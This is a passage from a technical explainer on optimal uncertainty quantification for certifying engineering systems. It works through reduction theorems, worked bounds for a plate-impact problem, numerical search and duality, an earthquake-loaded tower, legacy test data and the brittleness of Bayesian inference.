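To see why on the seesaw, suppose some of the clay lies at 0.1, some at 0.4 and some at the threshold of 0.8. If we move 4 grams from 0.4 to 0.1 and 3 grams from 0.4 to 0.8, the total weight stays the same, and so does the balance, because 7 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8. But there is now more clay at the threshold. Repeating this until nothing is left at 0.4 leaves clay in only two places, 0.1 and 0.8.

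In general, suppose the engineer knows n averages, such as a mean or the probability of a sub-range. The weights must also add up to 1, which makes n + 1 conditions. If a distribution uses more than n + 1 values, the engineer can always shift weight among them without breaking any condition. The failure probability changes in proportion to the amount shifted, so shifting in at least one of the two opposite directions does not lower it. The engineer can keep shifting in that direction until one value has no weight left, then repeat the process with the remaining values until there are at most n + 1. Extending the argument from lists of values to continuous distributions takes more advanced mathematics, which Owhadi and colleagues draw mainly from work by Winkler.

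If there are several independent inputs, the argument applies to one input at a time. With the distributions of the others fixed, the failure probability and all the conditions are again simple averages over the remaining input. The theorem therefore has this form: if n′ conditions involve the inputs jointly and n_i conditions involve input i alone, it is enough to consider distributions in which input i takes at most

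n′ + n_i + 1

different values. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification on moment class using canonical moments* (2018) puts it as a rule of thumb: with N pieces of information about an input, it is enough to pretend that the input takes at most N + 1 values. An interval for a mean counts as one piece, because the mean cannot be at both ends at once. The permitted range of an input does not count at all, since it only limits where the values may lie.

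In the plate-impact problem, the only condition is that the mean hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres, so thickness, angle and speed need just two values each. This reduces the search over all distributions to a search over nine numbers (six values and three weights). If the engineer also knows the median speed, speed may need a third value.

The theorem holds for any response function, however irregular, but the conditions must be linear in the distribution of each input. A known mean meets this requirement. A known variance does too if the engineer also knows the mean, because the two together determine the average of the input's square.

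When the response function is unknown as well, only its values at the few remaining combinations of inputs matter. With McDiarmid's information (the oscillations and the mean response), each input needs two settings, so three inputs give eight combinations. In the worst case, the response equals the threshold at some of these combinations and is as far below it at the others as the oscillations permit. To find the bound, a computer tries the possible sets of failing combinations and finds the weights that maximize the probability of failure for each set.

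### What each fact is worth

Owhadi and colleagues computed optimal upper bounds for the plate-impact problem with different amounts of information. In every row of the table, they assumed that the three inputs are independent and stay within their ranges. In all rows but the last, they also used the limits on the mean hole area.

| Information | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
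| Oscillations only, McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| Oscillations only, optimal bound | 43.7% |
| Formula for the hole area | 37.9% |
| Formula, and the median speed is 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| Formula, and the median angle is 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| Formula, and the angle is always 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| Formula, and every input is uniformly distributed | 3.8% |

The drop from 66.4 to 43.7 percent costs nothing, because the information is the same. Every later improvement depends on knowing something more.

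As in the seesaw example, the worst case behind the 37.9 percent has only two possible outcomes. Every shot hits the plate head-on at 2.289 kilometres per second, the speed at which the ball just fails to pierce the thickest plate. Each plate has either the maximum thickness, which gives no hole, or the minimum, which gives a hole of 8.86 square millimetres. To keep the average hole area at 5.5 square millimetres, at least 5.5/8.86 = 62.1 percent of the plates must be thin, so at most 37.9 percent of the shots make no hole.

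The worst angle is zero, even though a slanting shot pierces less easily, because the available information includes the mean hole area. If every shot hits at 30 degrees, the ball just fails to pierce the thickest plate at 2.505 kilometres per second, and at that speed it makes a hole of only 7.64 square millimetres in the thinnest. With holes this small, 72 percent of shots have to succeed to reach the same average, instead of 62 percent, which leaves the 28.0 percent in the table.

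The worst case also shows which tighter controls are worth paying for. Limiting the angle more strictly would leave the bound at 37.9 percent, because the worst case already has an angle of zero. Rejecting every plate thicker than 2.35 millimetres would reduce the bound to zero, because the formula then gives a hole even for the slowest shot at the steepest angle.

The figure for the median speed is slightly too low. The numerical search appears to have settled on head-on shots and missed a worse case. If every shot has a speed of 2.45 kilometres per second and an angle of 26.3 degrees, and 30.4 percent of the plates have the maximum thickness, the average hole is still just over 5.5 and 30.4 percent of the shots fail. Owhadi and colleagues label all such figures as outputs of an algorithm to distinguish them from theorems.

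Owhadi and colleagues argue that 28.0 percent is far above 3.8 percent because the two figures rest on different assumptions, not because the method is loose. The 3.8 percent is the exact failure probability if the three distributions are uniform, in which case L and U coincide. The 28.0 percent is the highest failure probability that any set of distributions consistent with the stated facts can have. They add that someone who already knew the true distributions could easily construct an admissible set with a bound of about 4 percent. It is hard to justify such a set without that knowledge.

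At a tolerance of 5 percent, only the information in the last row would be enough to certify the gun. With the formula and the mean area alone, the lower bound is zero, so the gun can be neither certified nor rejected.

More detailed information can close the gap almost completely. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* shows this for a smooth formula with five inputs and a true failure probability of 29.5 percent. The engineer divides the range of each input into equal parts and learns the probability that the input falls in each part. In some cases the engineer also learns the mean, or the mean and the variance, within each part.

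| Known about each input | Numbers per input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its range only | none | 0 | 100% |
| Probabilities of four parts | 4 | 1.9% | 88.4% |
| Probabilities and means of two parts | 4 | 13.2% | 62.3% |
| Probabilities, means and variances of eight parts | 24 | 29.25% | 29.88% |

For the same number of facts, adding means narrows the interval much more than using a finer division does. But the figures in these rows come from the true distributions, so they contain no sampling error. An engineer who could measure 24 such numbers for every input would already know the distributions quite well.

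Rare failures are harder to bound tightly. In a two-input example with a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the same amount of detail gives an interval from 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The upper bound is more than three times the true value, but an engineer with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ could still certify the system.

### When reducing an uncertainty does not help

Owhadi and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best bound that McDiarmid's information allows when there are two independent inputs. The formula depends on the inputs' oscillations, D₁ and D₂, where D₁ is the larger, and on M, the margin between the mean response and the threshold.

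| Margin | Optimal upper bound |
|---|---|
| M ≥ D₁ + D₂ | 0 |
| D₁ − D₂ ≤ M ≤ D₁ + D₂ | (D₁ + D₂ − M)² / (4D₁D₂) |
| M ≤ D₁ − D₂ | 1 − M/D₁ |

(The paper's introduction prints the first condition backwards, but the theorem has it right.) The first row holds because the response cannot rise above its mean by more than the sum of the oscillations. With oscillations of 10 and 6, a rise of 17 is therefore impossible, but McDiarmid's inequality still gives a bound of 1.4 percent.

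The last row is more surprising because D₂ does not appear in it. With oscillations of 10 and 6 and a margin of 4, the bound is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 even if the engineer removes all the uncertainty in the second input, reducing its oscillation from 6 to 0. In one worst case, the response is 4 above its mean with probability 0.6 and 6 below it with probability 0.4. The first input alone can cause this swing of 10, so learning about the second input does not rule it out. Reducing the larger oscillation from 10 to 8 lowers the bound to 0.52.

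McDiarmid's own formula obscures this. A bound of 60 percent was justified from the start, but the formula gives 79 percent when the second oscillation is 6 and 73 percent when it is 0, so reducing the oscillation appears to improve the bound.

The plate-impact problem has three inputs, but the angle does not affect its optimal bound. The 43.7 percent comes from the middle row of the table, with the oscillations for thickness and speed:

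(8.86 + 7.20 − 5.5)² / (4 × 8.86 × 7.20) = 0.437.

Fixing the angle exactly would leave this bound unchanged, while the result of McDiarmid's inequality would fall from 66.4 to 62.9 percent.

Owhadi and colleagues find the same effect in a physical model of fluid seeping through porous rock. The two uncertain inputs are the permeability of the rock and the strength of the fluid source, and the response is the logarithm of the pressure at one point. If the engineer knows the source strength to within a factor of 20 and the permeability to within a factor of 2, the probability that the logarithm exceeds its mean by 2 or more is at most 33 percent. A perfect map of the permeability would not lower that bound. They conclude that in systems with several modules or scales, the overall uncertainty may not shrink until engineers reduce the dominant local uncertainty.

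This conclusion applies only to the bound, and the true failure probability may well change when an input varies less. An engineer who knows only the oscillations cannot prove that it does. The order of the improvements also matters. If the first oscillation has already fallen from 10 to 6, removing the second lowers the bound from 0.44 to 0.33.

For more than three inputs, Owhadi and colleagues give an explicit formula only for large margins. For smaller margins, the engineer has to compute the bound numerically. The formula covers Wallstrom's example of four inputs that each contribute between 0 and 25. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the optimal bound requires a margin of 99.4, just under the sum of the four oscillations, while McDiarmid's requires 161. The optimal margin is still about twice the margin at which failure becomes impossible, because the bound uses only the oscillations and not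 the fact that the response never exceeds 100. Sun notes in his study of magnesium plates that only a different kind of information can improve an optimal bound.

### Implausible worst cases

The worst case that a bound allows for can be unrealistic. For example, no factory makes plates in only two thicknesses, the thinnest and the thickest that the buyer will accept. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports the same criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, which is exact only for distributions that many people consider unrealistic. A designer who has to allow for such cases may pay for strength that the structure will never need.

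One remedy is to use further knowledge to narrow the admissible set. Engineers often have good reason to believe that a quantity is *unimodal*, meaning that its probability density has a single peak. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the closely related field of choosing decisions by their worst case over a set of distributions, recommends this condition for eliminating distributions with only a few values. Carl Friedrich Gauss used it in 1821, and it reduces Chebyshev's bound to four ninths of its value. For the floor beam, the bound falls from 6.2 to 2.8 percent. That is still about seven times the failure probability under the Gumbel curve, so the two-valued worst case does not account for most of the gap.

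The condition also has to be true. When plates come from two suppliers, the distribution of their thickness can easily have two peaks, and the two-valued worst case then roughly approximates a distribution that could occur.

Owhadi and Scovel place OUQ between designing for the worst value of every input at once and a full probability calculation, because an admissible set can incorporate the assumption that the inputs are independent without specifying their distributions.

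### Choosing the next experiment

If the verdict is "cannot decide", the engineer needs more information and can work out in advance which measurement is likely to show whether the system is safe. For each proposed measurement, Owhadi and colleagues compute the range of results possible if the system is safe and the range possible if it is unsafe. The less the two ranges overlap, the more useful the measurement.

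Take the seesaw with a mean of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, and suppose the tolerance is 10 percent. The upper bound of 25 percent is too high to certify the system. One option is to measure the standard deviation of the response. If more than 10 percent of the responses reach 0.8, the standard deviation must be above 0.2, and it can be as high as 0.4. If the system is safe, the standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 0.374. The possible outcomes are therefore:

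| Measured standard deviation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The system is safe |
| Between 0.2 and 0.374 | No conclusion |
| Between 0.374 and 0.4 | The system is unsafe |
| Above 0.4 | At least one assumption is false |

The last row follows because a distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.2 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.4. If an engineer measures a standard deviation of 0.45, then the mean, the range or the measurement is wrong, and the original bound of 25 percent is no longer justified.

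Measuring the median would be a poorer choice. The median can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4 in a safe system and from 0 to 0.3 in an unsafe one, so only a median above 0.3 would prove the system safe, and no median could prove it unsafe.

These ranges are reliable only if the search finds the true extremes. Owhadi and colleagues consider an experiment to measure the share of plate-impact shots faster than 2.45 kilometres per second. At a tolerance of 10 percent, their search found that this share can be at most 0.9 if the system is unsafe, so a measured share of 0.95 would certify it as safe. But in the worst case for shots at 30 degrees, every shot travels at 2.505 kilometres per second, so the share is 1, and 28 percent of the shots fail. The search missed this case, so the experiment could certify an unsafe system.

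Another criterion is to choose the experiment whose least helpful possible result would narrow the interval between L and U the most. For the plate-impact problem, Owhadi and colleagues compared measurements of the mean and the variance of each input. The best first choice was the variance of the thickness and, given its result, the best second choice was the mean thickness. A model of the likely results can guide the choice. If the model is poor, the engineer wastes some experiments but does not get a false bound.

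Planning a series of experiments has been compared to the board game Clue, in which a player picks each question to rule out as many suspects as possible. *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification* (McKerns, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) proposes similar calculations for research facilities where scientists compete for time on a particle or X-ray beam. Instrument scientists usually estimate the time an experiment needs with a cautious rule of thumb, which wastes a good deal of beam time. An optimal bound could give the shortest time that guarantees good enough data.

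So far, each measurement has returned an exact value. Real tests return random samples, so it is no longer obvious what "the tightest bound" means. Owhadi and Scovel explain that an estimate now depends on the data, so it can be close to the truth for one sample and far from it for another. Choosing the best estimate requires first deciding how to weigh errors of different sizes. A simpler option is to replace the exact value with a confidence interval. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation in the seesaw example runs from 0.15 to 0.19, the engineer can certify the system at that confidence. If it runs from 0.17 to 0.23, the engineer cannot decide without more samples.

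## Can the tightest bounds be computed for real structures and materials?

The reduction theorem turns the plate-impact problem into a search over nine numbers, but a computer still has to find the nine that give the highest failure probability. Most optimisation methods follow the slope of the function they maximise, which helps little here because a small change in a plate thickness usually leaves the failure probability unchanged. The probability jumps when a combination of thickness, angle and speed stops making a hole.

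### Evolutionary search

Owhadi and colleagues used *differential evolution*, a method that needs no slopes, in an optimisation package called *mystic*. McKerns, Owhadi and colleagues (2010), in *The optimal uncertainty algorithm in the mystic framework*, describe the procedure for the plate:

1. Generate 40 random candidates. Each is a list of possible thicknesses, angles and speeds with their weights.
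2. Make new candidates by taking the best one so far and adding 0.9 times the difference between two others.
3. Repair each new candidate. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and if the mean hole area is outside the permitted range, run a smaller search for values that bring it back.
4. Compute the failure probability of each candidate by adding up the weights of all combinations that make no hole. Keep the better candidates.
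5. Stop when the highest probability has changed by less than 0.0001 in ten rounds.

The repair step makes every candidate that the search compares admissible. McKerns and colleagues expect the search to converge faster this way than if it discarded candidates that break a constraint. Owhadi and colleagues computed four bounds from the hole-area formula. Each took between 14,550 and 22,700 evaluations, though about half as many were usually enough for four correct digits. A computer can easily evaluate a formula that many times, but if each evaluation were a one-hour simulation, 15,000 of them would take about 20 months on one machine.

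### Errors on the unsafe side

Every scenario that the search keeps is admissible, so the system could have the failure probability that the search reports, but the true worst case may be higher. If the search stops too early, its "upper bound" is too low, and an engineer who compares it with the tolerance may certify an unsafe system. A search for the lower bound L that stops too early gives a value that is too high, and the engineer may reject a safe system. A search can prove only the verdict "cannot decide", because that takes just one admissible scenario on each side of the tolerance.

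Convergence is weak evidence that the search has found the maximum. The calculation with a known median speed used the most evaluations of the four, and its result of 30.0 percent had settled to four digits after 9,350 evaluations, but the search had missed the scenario with 30.4 percent. For the proposed experiment on the share of fast shots, Owhadi and colleagues ran about ten times as many rounds as they normally needed, and the search still missed the decisive case. Once the candidates have gathered around one scenario, they differ little, so further rounds explore only similar scenarios.

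Restarting from other random candidates helps, and so does a wider search. Owhadi and colleagues allowed each input five values instead of two and got the same 37.9 percent for the basic plate problem. The agreement makes the figure more credible, but they concede they have no theorem that guarantees convergence.

### Bounds from the safe side

*Duality*, a method from optimisation theory, bounds the worst-case failure probability from above. In the seesaw example, responses lie between 0 and 1, the mean response is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. Consider a step function that equals 0 for safe responses and 1 from the threshold upwards. Its average is the failure probability. Any straight line that is never below the step has an average at least as large, and the engineer can calculate that average from the mean response alone.

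The line y/0.8 touches the step at 0 and at 0.8, and its height at the mean, 0.2/0.8 or 25 percent, is the optimal bound. The line 0.1 + 1.125y also stays above the step, so it gives a valid but looser bound of 32.5 percent. An engineer who stops looking for better lines too early therefore gets a looser bound but never certifies an unsafe system.

The same idea works for the plate. The formula gives a largest hole of about 9.5 square millimetres, so the quantity 1 − area/9.5 equals 1 when there is no hole and is never negative. With a mean area of at least 5.5, the failure probability is at most 1 − 5.5/9.5, or 42 percent. The optimal bound for this information must therefore lie between the 37.9 percent that the search found and 42 percent. Part of the gap exists because the 42 percent bound does not use independence.

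The difficulty is in proving that the line stays above the step for every possible input. For a complicated response function this requires another search for a maximum, and if that search stops early, the guarantee is gone. Han, Tao and colleagues (2013), in *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, identify a class of problems where this difficulty disappears. They require three things:

- The quantity to be bounded is the average of a function made up of *concave* pieces (pieces that curve downwards or are straight), taking the highest piece at each point. A failure probability qualifies if the failing inputs form a convex region, or a few of them.
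- Any known inequality limits the average of a function made up of convex pieces, taking the lowest at each point. An upper limit on a variance qualifies when the mean is known, and so does a limit on the probability of leaving a convex region.
- Any known equality concerns the average of a linear function, such as a mean.

Under these conditions, two point masses that lie on the same pieces can be merged at their weighted average without breaking a constraint or lowering the result, so at most one point mass is needed for each combination of pieces. Han and colleagues then optimise over the weights and the products of weight and position, instead of the positions. This makes the problem convex, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard solvers can return a dual bound along with the worst case.

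Their formulation can also use facts that older ones could not. If only the mean and standard deviation of a response are known, the probability that it lies at least 0.75 standard deviations above the mean can be as high as 64 percent. If the engineer also knows that the average distance from the mean is no larger than for a normal curve, the limit drops to 53 percent. For a normal curve, the probability is 23 percent.

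The plate problem does not qualify because its inputs are assumed to be independent. A mixture of two distributions with independent inputs generally has dependent inputs, so the admissible set is not convex. Dropping the independence assumption makes the problem convex, and the resulting bound is valid but may be much looser. The number of pieces can also become unmanageable. A single convex failure region and ten known limits of two pieces each already give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations.

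Han and colleagues also describe a use outside mechanics. A power network operator wants to know the highest possible average cost of generation, but knows only a few facts about the distribution of the temperatures that drive demand. The lowest cost at given temperatures is the optimal value of a linear program, and they show that this cost, as a function of temperature, has the required concave pieces.

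### Choosing a design by its worst case

Duality also helps a designer find the design with the best worst case. This problem involves minimising, over designs, a maximum over distributions. Duality replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, so the two minimisations merge into one. Han and colleagues note that this single problem is convex if the cost is convex in the design variables.

The calculation for the floor beam is short enough to do by hand. The yearly maximum load has a mean of 20 kilonewtons per metre and a standard deviation of 2, and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year. The table gives the smallest section modulus that meets this tolerance.

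| Assumed about the yearly maximum load | Section modulus needed (cm³) |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 494 |
| Gumbel distribution | 602 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 3,960 |
| Never above 30 kN/m | just over 540 |

The third beam is about eight times as large as the first because it has to withstand a load of 220 kilonewtons per metre once in 10,000 years. No ordinary floor could hold that much. The engineer may well be able to state a defensible limit on the load, which would save far more steel here than any improvement in the optimisation.

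### A steel tower in an earthquake

The most ambitious test in the original work uses an electrical tower with 198 steel members. Owhadi and colleagues count the tower as failed if any member stretches or shortens enough to deform permanently, which happens at a strain of about 0.0012. Below that strain the tower behaves elastically, so standard equations give its response to a given ground motion.

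They assumed much less about the ground motion. They modeled the earthquake source as a series of 20 impulses. Each impulse has a random strength in three directions, with a mean of zero and a maximum that depends on the earthquake's magnitude and distance. Each lasts up to 6 seconds, with a mean duration between 1 and 2 seconds. The strengths and durations are all independent, but their distributions are otherwise unknown. The rock and soil between the source and the tower filter the motion in an unknown way, described by 20 coefficients that are constrained only by limits on their values.

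The reduction theorem leaves two possible values for each strength and each duration, and a single worst filter. Owhadi and colleagues count 180 variables in the resulting search. For an earthquake 25 kilometres away, the upper bound on the failure probability follows an S-shaped curve, from near 0 for weak earthquakes to near 100 percent for strong ones. It rises steeply around magnitude 6.5, where it is 63.1 percent. The calculation took about 24 hours on 40 processors in parallel.

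A bound of 63.1 percent does not mean that the tower is likely to fall. Because the filter is free to vary, the worst case can be an earthquake whose energy is concentrated at the tower's resonant frequencies. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out much of what seismologists know and present the study as a test of feasibility.

Sampling error also limits the results at the low end of the curve. Sixty strengths and 20 durations with two values each have 2⁸⁰ combinations, too many to add up, so the program estimated each candidate's failure probability from 5,000 random samples. At a failure probability of 63 percent, this causes an error of about 0.7 percentage points. But 5,000 samples without a failure only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is below 6 in 10,000. With this sample size, the method could not certify the tower at a tolerance of 1 in 10,000,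 even for a weak earthquake.

In another version, Owhadi and colleagues describe the ground motion by 600 coefficients, six for each of 100 frequencies. They assume that the total strength is limited and that the average strength at each frequency follows a profile fitted to a 1980 earthquake at Livermore, California. Engineers commonly test structures with artificial earthquakes that have such a profile, but this checks only one of the distributions that share it.

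Since this version does not assume independence, duality applies. The direct approach would need 601 point masses with 600 coordinates each, or about 361,000 numbers. The dual problem has about 1,200 variables, and the program solved it in about 15 hours, producing upper and lower curves against magnitude. However, at each step the program had to find the most damaging ground motion for the current weights, and it searched for this with differential evolution. If the search missed the maximum, the upper curve is too low, so the safe-side guarantee holds in theory but not for the computed numbers.

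### Old test data

Sometimes an engineer has only an archive of old test results and can neither run new tests nor evaluate a trusted formula. The old tests may not resemble the conditions of use, so counting failures in them does not establish how likely failure is in use. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* shows that the results are still informative if the response is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it cannot change faster than a known rate as an input changes. Each old result then limits the response at nearby inputs.

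A simple example is a system with one input between 0 and 1, whose response changes by at most 1 per unit of input. It fails if the response is zero or less, and its mean response is at least 0.5. Without any data, the response could be 0 at one end of the range and 1 at the other, so up to half of all cases could fail. If an old test at input 0.375 gave a response of 0.125, the response can be no higher than 0.75 anywhere. A mean of 0.5 then requires at least 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, of the cases to have a response above zero, so the bound on the share that fail falls to one third.

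Further test results do not always lower the bound. A result of 0.1 at input 0 changes nothing, because the worst case is already consistent with it. A result of 0.6 at input 1 lowers the bound to 26 percent. If tests at 0.25 and 0.75 had both given more than 0.25, failure would be impossible, because every input is within 0.25 of one of those two points.

In the study's main example, an archive of impact tests, 2 of the 32 results determine the bound, and the other 30 could be discarded without changing it. The study's algorithm therefore starts with no data and adds old results only while some remaining result contradicts the current worst case. Leaving out data is safe because it can only enlarge the admissible set. But the program searches for each worst case with differential evolution, which can miss the true worst case and so again give a bound that is too low.

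The bounds depend mostly on the known rate of change. Old data can show that a proposed rate is too low, if two results differ by more than it permits, but they cannot confirm that it is high enough. Without some such assumption, a finite number of tests cannot limit how the system might respond to inputs between those tested.

### Adding local information

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, a recent paper by Jin and Sun at the University of Kentucky, uses many more known facts because it describes each part of an input's range separately. The repair step in mystic becomes too slow when there are dozens of constraints.

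Jin and Sun avoid repairs by describing each distribution with *canonical moments*. A canonical moment is a number from 0 to 1 that shows where an average, such as the mean or the mean square, lies between the lowest and highest values that the preceding averages allow. The known facts fix some of these numbers, and any choice of the rest gives a distribution that satisfies all the constraints. Canonical moments also halve the number of variables, because the program no longer searches for positions and weights separately.

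Two of Jin and Sun's five groups of test problems are close to real engineering. One is a roof truss of concrete and steel with eight uncertain inputs. The other is a magnesium alloy plate 3.5 millimetres thick, hit by a steel ball at about 200 metres per second, with ten uncertain inputs. The plate fails if its back bulges by 9.3 millimetres or more. For the truss, they added local information about four inputs and used only the ranges of the other four.

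| Known about each refined input | Roof truss, upper bound | Magnesium plate, lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Its range only | 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Probabilities of four parts | 12.5% | 0 to 11.4% |
| Probabilities and means of two parts | 2.5% | 0 to 7.2% |
| Probabilities, means and variances of eight parts | 0.0086% | 1.31 to 1.36% |
| Failure probability under the full distributions | 0.00005% | 1.34% |

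The truss could be certified at a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, although the upper bound on its failure probability is still about 170 times the simulated value. The lower bound stays at zero throughout.

Information helps most when it concerns inputs near the boundary between safe and failed. In one of the simpler tests, the response is a single input that follows a normal curve, and failure begins at 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. The range is divided into eight equal parts, and the part containing this point runs from 0 to 1.25 and holds 39 percent of the probability. Even with three moments known in every part, the bounds on the failure probability are 14 and 36 percent, while the true value is 24 percent. Dividing the range exactly at 0.7 would give the true value, but only because the engineer would already know the failure probability.

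The narrow interval for the magnesium plate is less certain than it looks. Each of the ten inputs has eight parts with three point masses in each, which gives 24¹⁰ combinations, so the program estimated each failure probability from 50,000 samples. An estimate of 1.34 percent has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, as much as the width of the interval. For a problem with five inputs, Jin and Sun report bounds of 29.25 and 29.88 percent in their main results, but they got 28.99 and 30.31 percent in a separate check with the same information and number of samples.

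Sampling also tends to push the computed upper bound up, because a search for the maximum favors candidates whose samples happen to contain too many failures. In the five-input check, the upper bound did fall as the number of samples grew. Stopping the search early pushes the bound down. Neither error has a guaranteed limit, so we can't assume they cancel.

The model of the plate adds another error. One full simulation takes 649 seconds on a single processor core. Even with the smallest settings in the range that Jin and Sun report, the richest case needs about 24 billion evaluations, which would take roughly 500,000 years at that speed. They therefore trained a neural network on simulations from a set of 10,000 and used it as a surrogate for the full simulation. Its typical error in predicting the bulge is 0.007 millimetres. If its predictions were too low by that much near the threshold,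 the calculated failure probability would be too low by about 0.09 percentage points, nearly twice the width of the interval.

These problems grow as failures become rarer. Jin and Sun raised the plate's threshold until only about 1 in 1,000 impacts caused failure. Using less detailed information (the probabilities and means of four parts), they obtained an upper bound nearly seven times the reference value. For a failure probability near 10⁻⁷ in a problem with many inputs, they estimate that each candidate would need about a billion samples. They suggest borrowing importance sampling or subset simulation from ordinary reliability analysis, but have not yet done so.

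## How far can a certificate be wrong when its assumptions are?

The optimal bounds L and U are guaranteed to enclose the true failure probability only if the real response function and input distribution belong to the admissible set, an assumption Owhadi and colleagues state at the outset. If they don't belong to it, the true probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The calculation detects a false assumption only if the accepted facts contradict each other, and a false assumption is often consistent with the other facts.

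### When one assumption fails

A small error in the mean matters most when the tolerated failure probability is small. McDiarmid's inequality guarantees a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ when the margin between the mean and the threshold is 3.22 diameters. If the true mean is closer to the threshold than assumed by a tenth of that margin, the bound rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸. If it is closer by a fifth, the bound rises to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

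A limit on the inputs needs evidence as strong as the certificate itself. If the yearly maximum load on the floor beam never exceeds 30 kilonewtons per metre, a beam with a section modulus just over 540 cubic centimetres cannot fail. But if the load exceeds 30 in one year out of 1,000, that beam fails in nearly every year when it does, about ten times as often as a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows.

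The error from wrongly assuming independence can be small or very large. In the plate-impact problem, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 37.9 percent with independent inputs. If the fastest shots instead always meet plates about 1.7 millimetres thick, and the slowest meet the thickest plates, 42 percent of shots can fail with the same mean hole area. But in the earlier example of a hundred inputs that all follow the weather, assuming independence gave a bound of 2 × 10⁻²² when the true probability was one half.

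Errors in the model can be just as serious. According to the hole-area formula, rejecting every plate thicker than 2.35 millimetres makes failure impossible. Suppose, however, that the real speed needed to pierce a plate is 5 percent higher than the formula gives, that every shot arrives at 2.1 kilometres per second and an angle of 20.8 degrees, and that 27 percent of the plates are 2.35 millimetres thick. Then 27 percent of the shots fail. The mean hole area is still 5.5 square millimetres, so checking the mean would not reveal the error.

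Finally, conditions change. If a new tenant raises the beam's average yearly maximum load from 20 to 22, with the same standard deviation of 2, the failure probability under a normal distribution rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 520. The worst-case bound for a known mean and standard deviation was so loose to begin with that it rises only from 6.2 to 10.7 percent.

### Bayesian brittleness

An engineer who is unsure of the input distribution can put a prior on the possible distributions and update it with data. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) showed that two engineers with nearly the same prior can reach completely different conclusions from the same data.

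Their theorems take two forms. In the first, the engineers agree on any finite number of features of the unknown distribution, such as the probable values of its first thousand moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on). In the second, their models differ by an arbitrarily small amount in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. In both cases, if the instruments are precise enough, the engineers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, however many samples they have. The second form also holds for the Prokhorov metric, which tolerates small shifts in the values as well. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the longer companion paper, proves that for an unknown distribution on values between 0 and 1, the estimated mean can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1.

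The theorems apply to continuous measurements, but Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 91.0 percent. Someone who thinks the bag holds 100 coins would calculate 91.2 percent. Conservative Bayesian inference falls into this safer case because it uses only passes and failures.

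Suppose an engineer is 99.9 percent sure that a system is safe. Whether it is safe or not, test readings are spread about evenly between 0 and 1. The first reading is 0.500, to the nearest 0.001. That reading is equally probable in either case, so the engineer remains 99.9 percent sure.

A colleague uses the same model with one alteration. Under the safe hypothesis, readings between 0.4995 and 0.5005 are a billion times less probable, and the missing probability is spread over the other readings. This moves only 0.1 percent of the probability. But after the same reading, the colleague's belief that the system is safe is

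0.999 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001),

or about one in a million. Owhadi and colleagues use a gap of the same depth in their own example, where it moves the estimate of a mean from one half to nearly 1.

### Replies to the brittleness theorems

Owhadi and colleagues answer the objection that nobody would build a model with a gap exactly where the data later fell. They point out that the worst prior always depends on the data when analysts test how sensitive a conclusion is, so the objection would rule out all such tests. They also show that the highest expected failure probability can rise sharply without a deep gap. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the engineer expects the mean response to be 0.375. Before any data, the highest expected failure probability is 50 percent. Now suppose the candidate distributions may make each data point up to 10 percent more or less probable than a reference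 distribution does. After very precise measurements, the highest value is 87 percent with ten data points and 99 percent with 25. If all candidates made the data equally probable, the figure would stay at 50 percent, but the engineer would learn nothing from the data.

A better reply is to average over the data that might have occurred. Before the test, the chance of a reading in the gap was only 0.1 percent, so the two engineers would almost always have agreed. Owhadi and colleagues accept that the worst case for given data is not the only measure of robustness, but add that averaging does not remove the problem entirely. Two engineers can have almost identical priors even though one gives the true distribution a tiny weight and the other gives it none. With enough data, the first can learn the true distribution, but the second never will.

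Another reply is that total variation is the wrong measure of closeness and that *relative entropy* (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence) should be used instead. Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so it penalises a model that makes an observable value nearly impossible. Owhadi and colleagues object that a finite set of data cannot show that a model is close to reality in relative entropy. The divergence between two distributions over unknown functions, such as the solutions of physical equations, is usually infinite. They also cite a result that sensitivity to small changes measured this way grows without limit as data accumulate.

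*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) changes the update instead, conditioning on the data being close to what was observed rather than equal to it. With relative entropy as the measure of closeness, this is approximately the same as raising the likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the factor of a billion in the example shrinks to about 8, and the colleague remains 99.2 percent sure that the system is safe. Learning is also slower, because 1,000 observations now count as 100. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies the method to blood cell measurements, where the samples are so large that even a slightly wrong model distorts the results.

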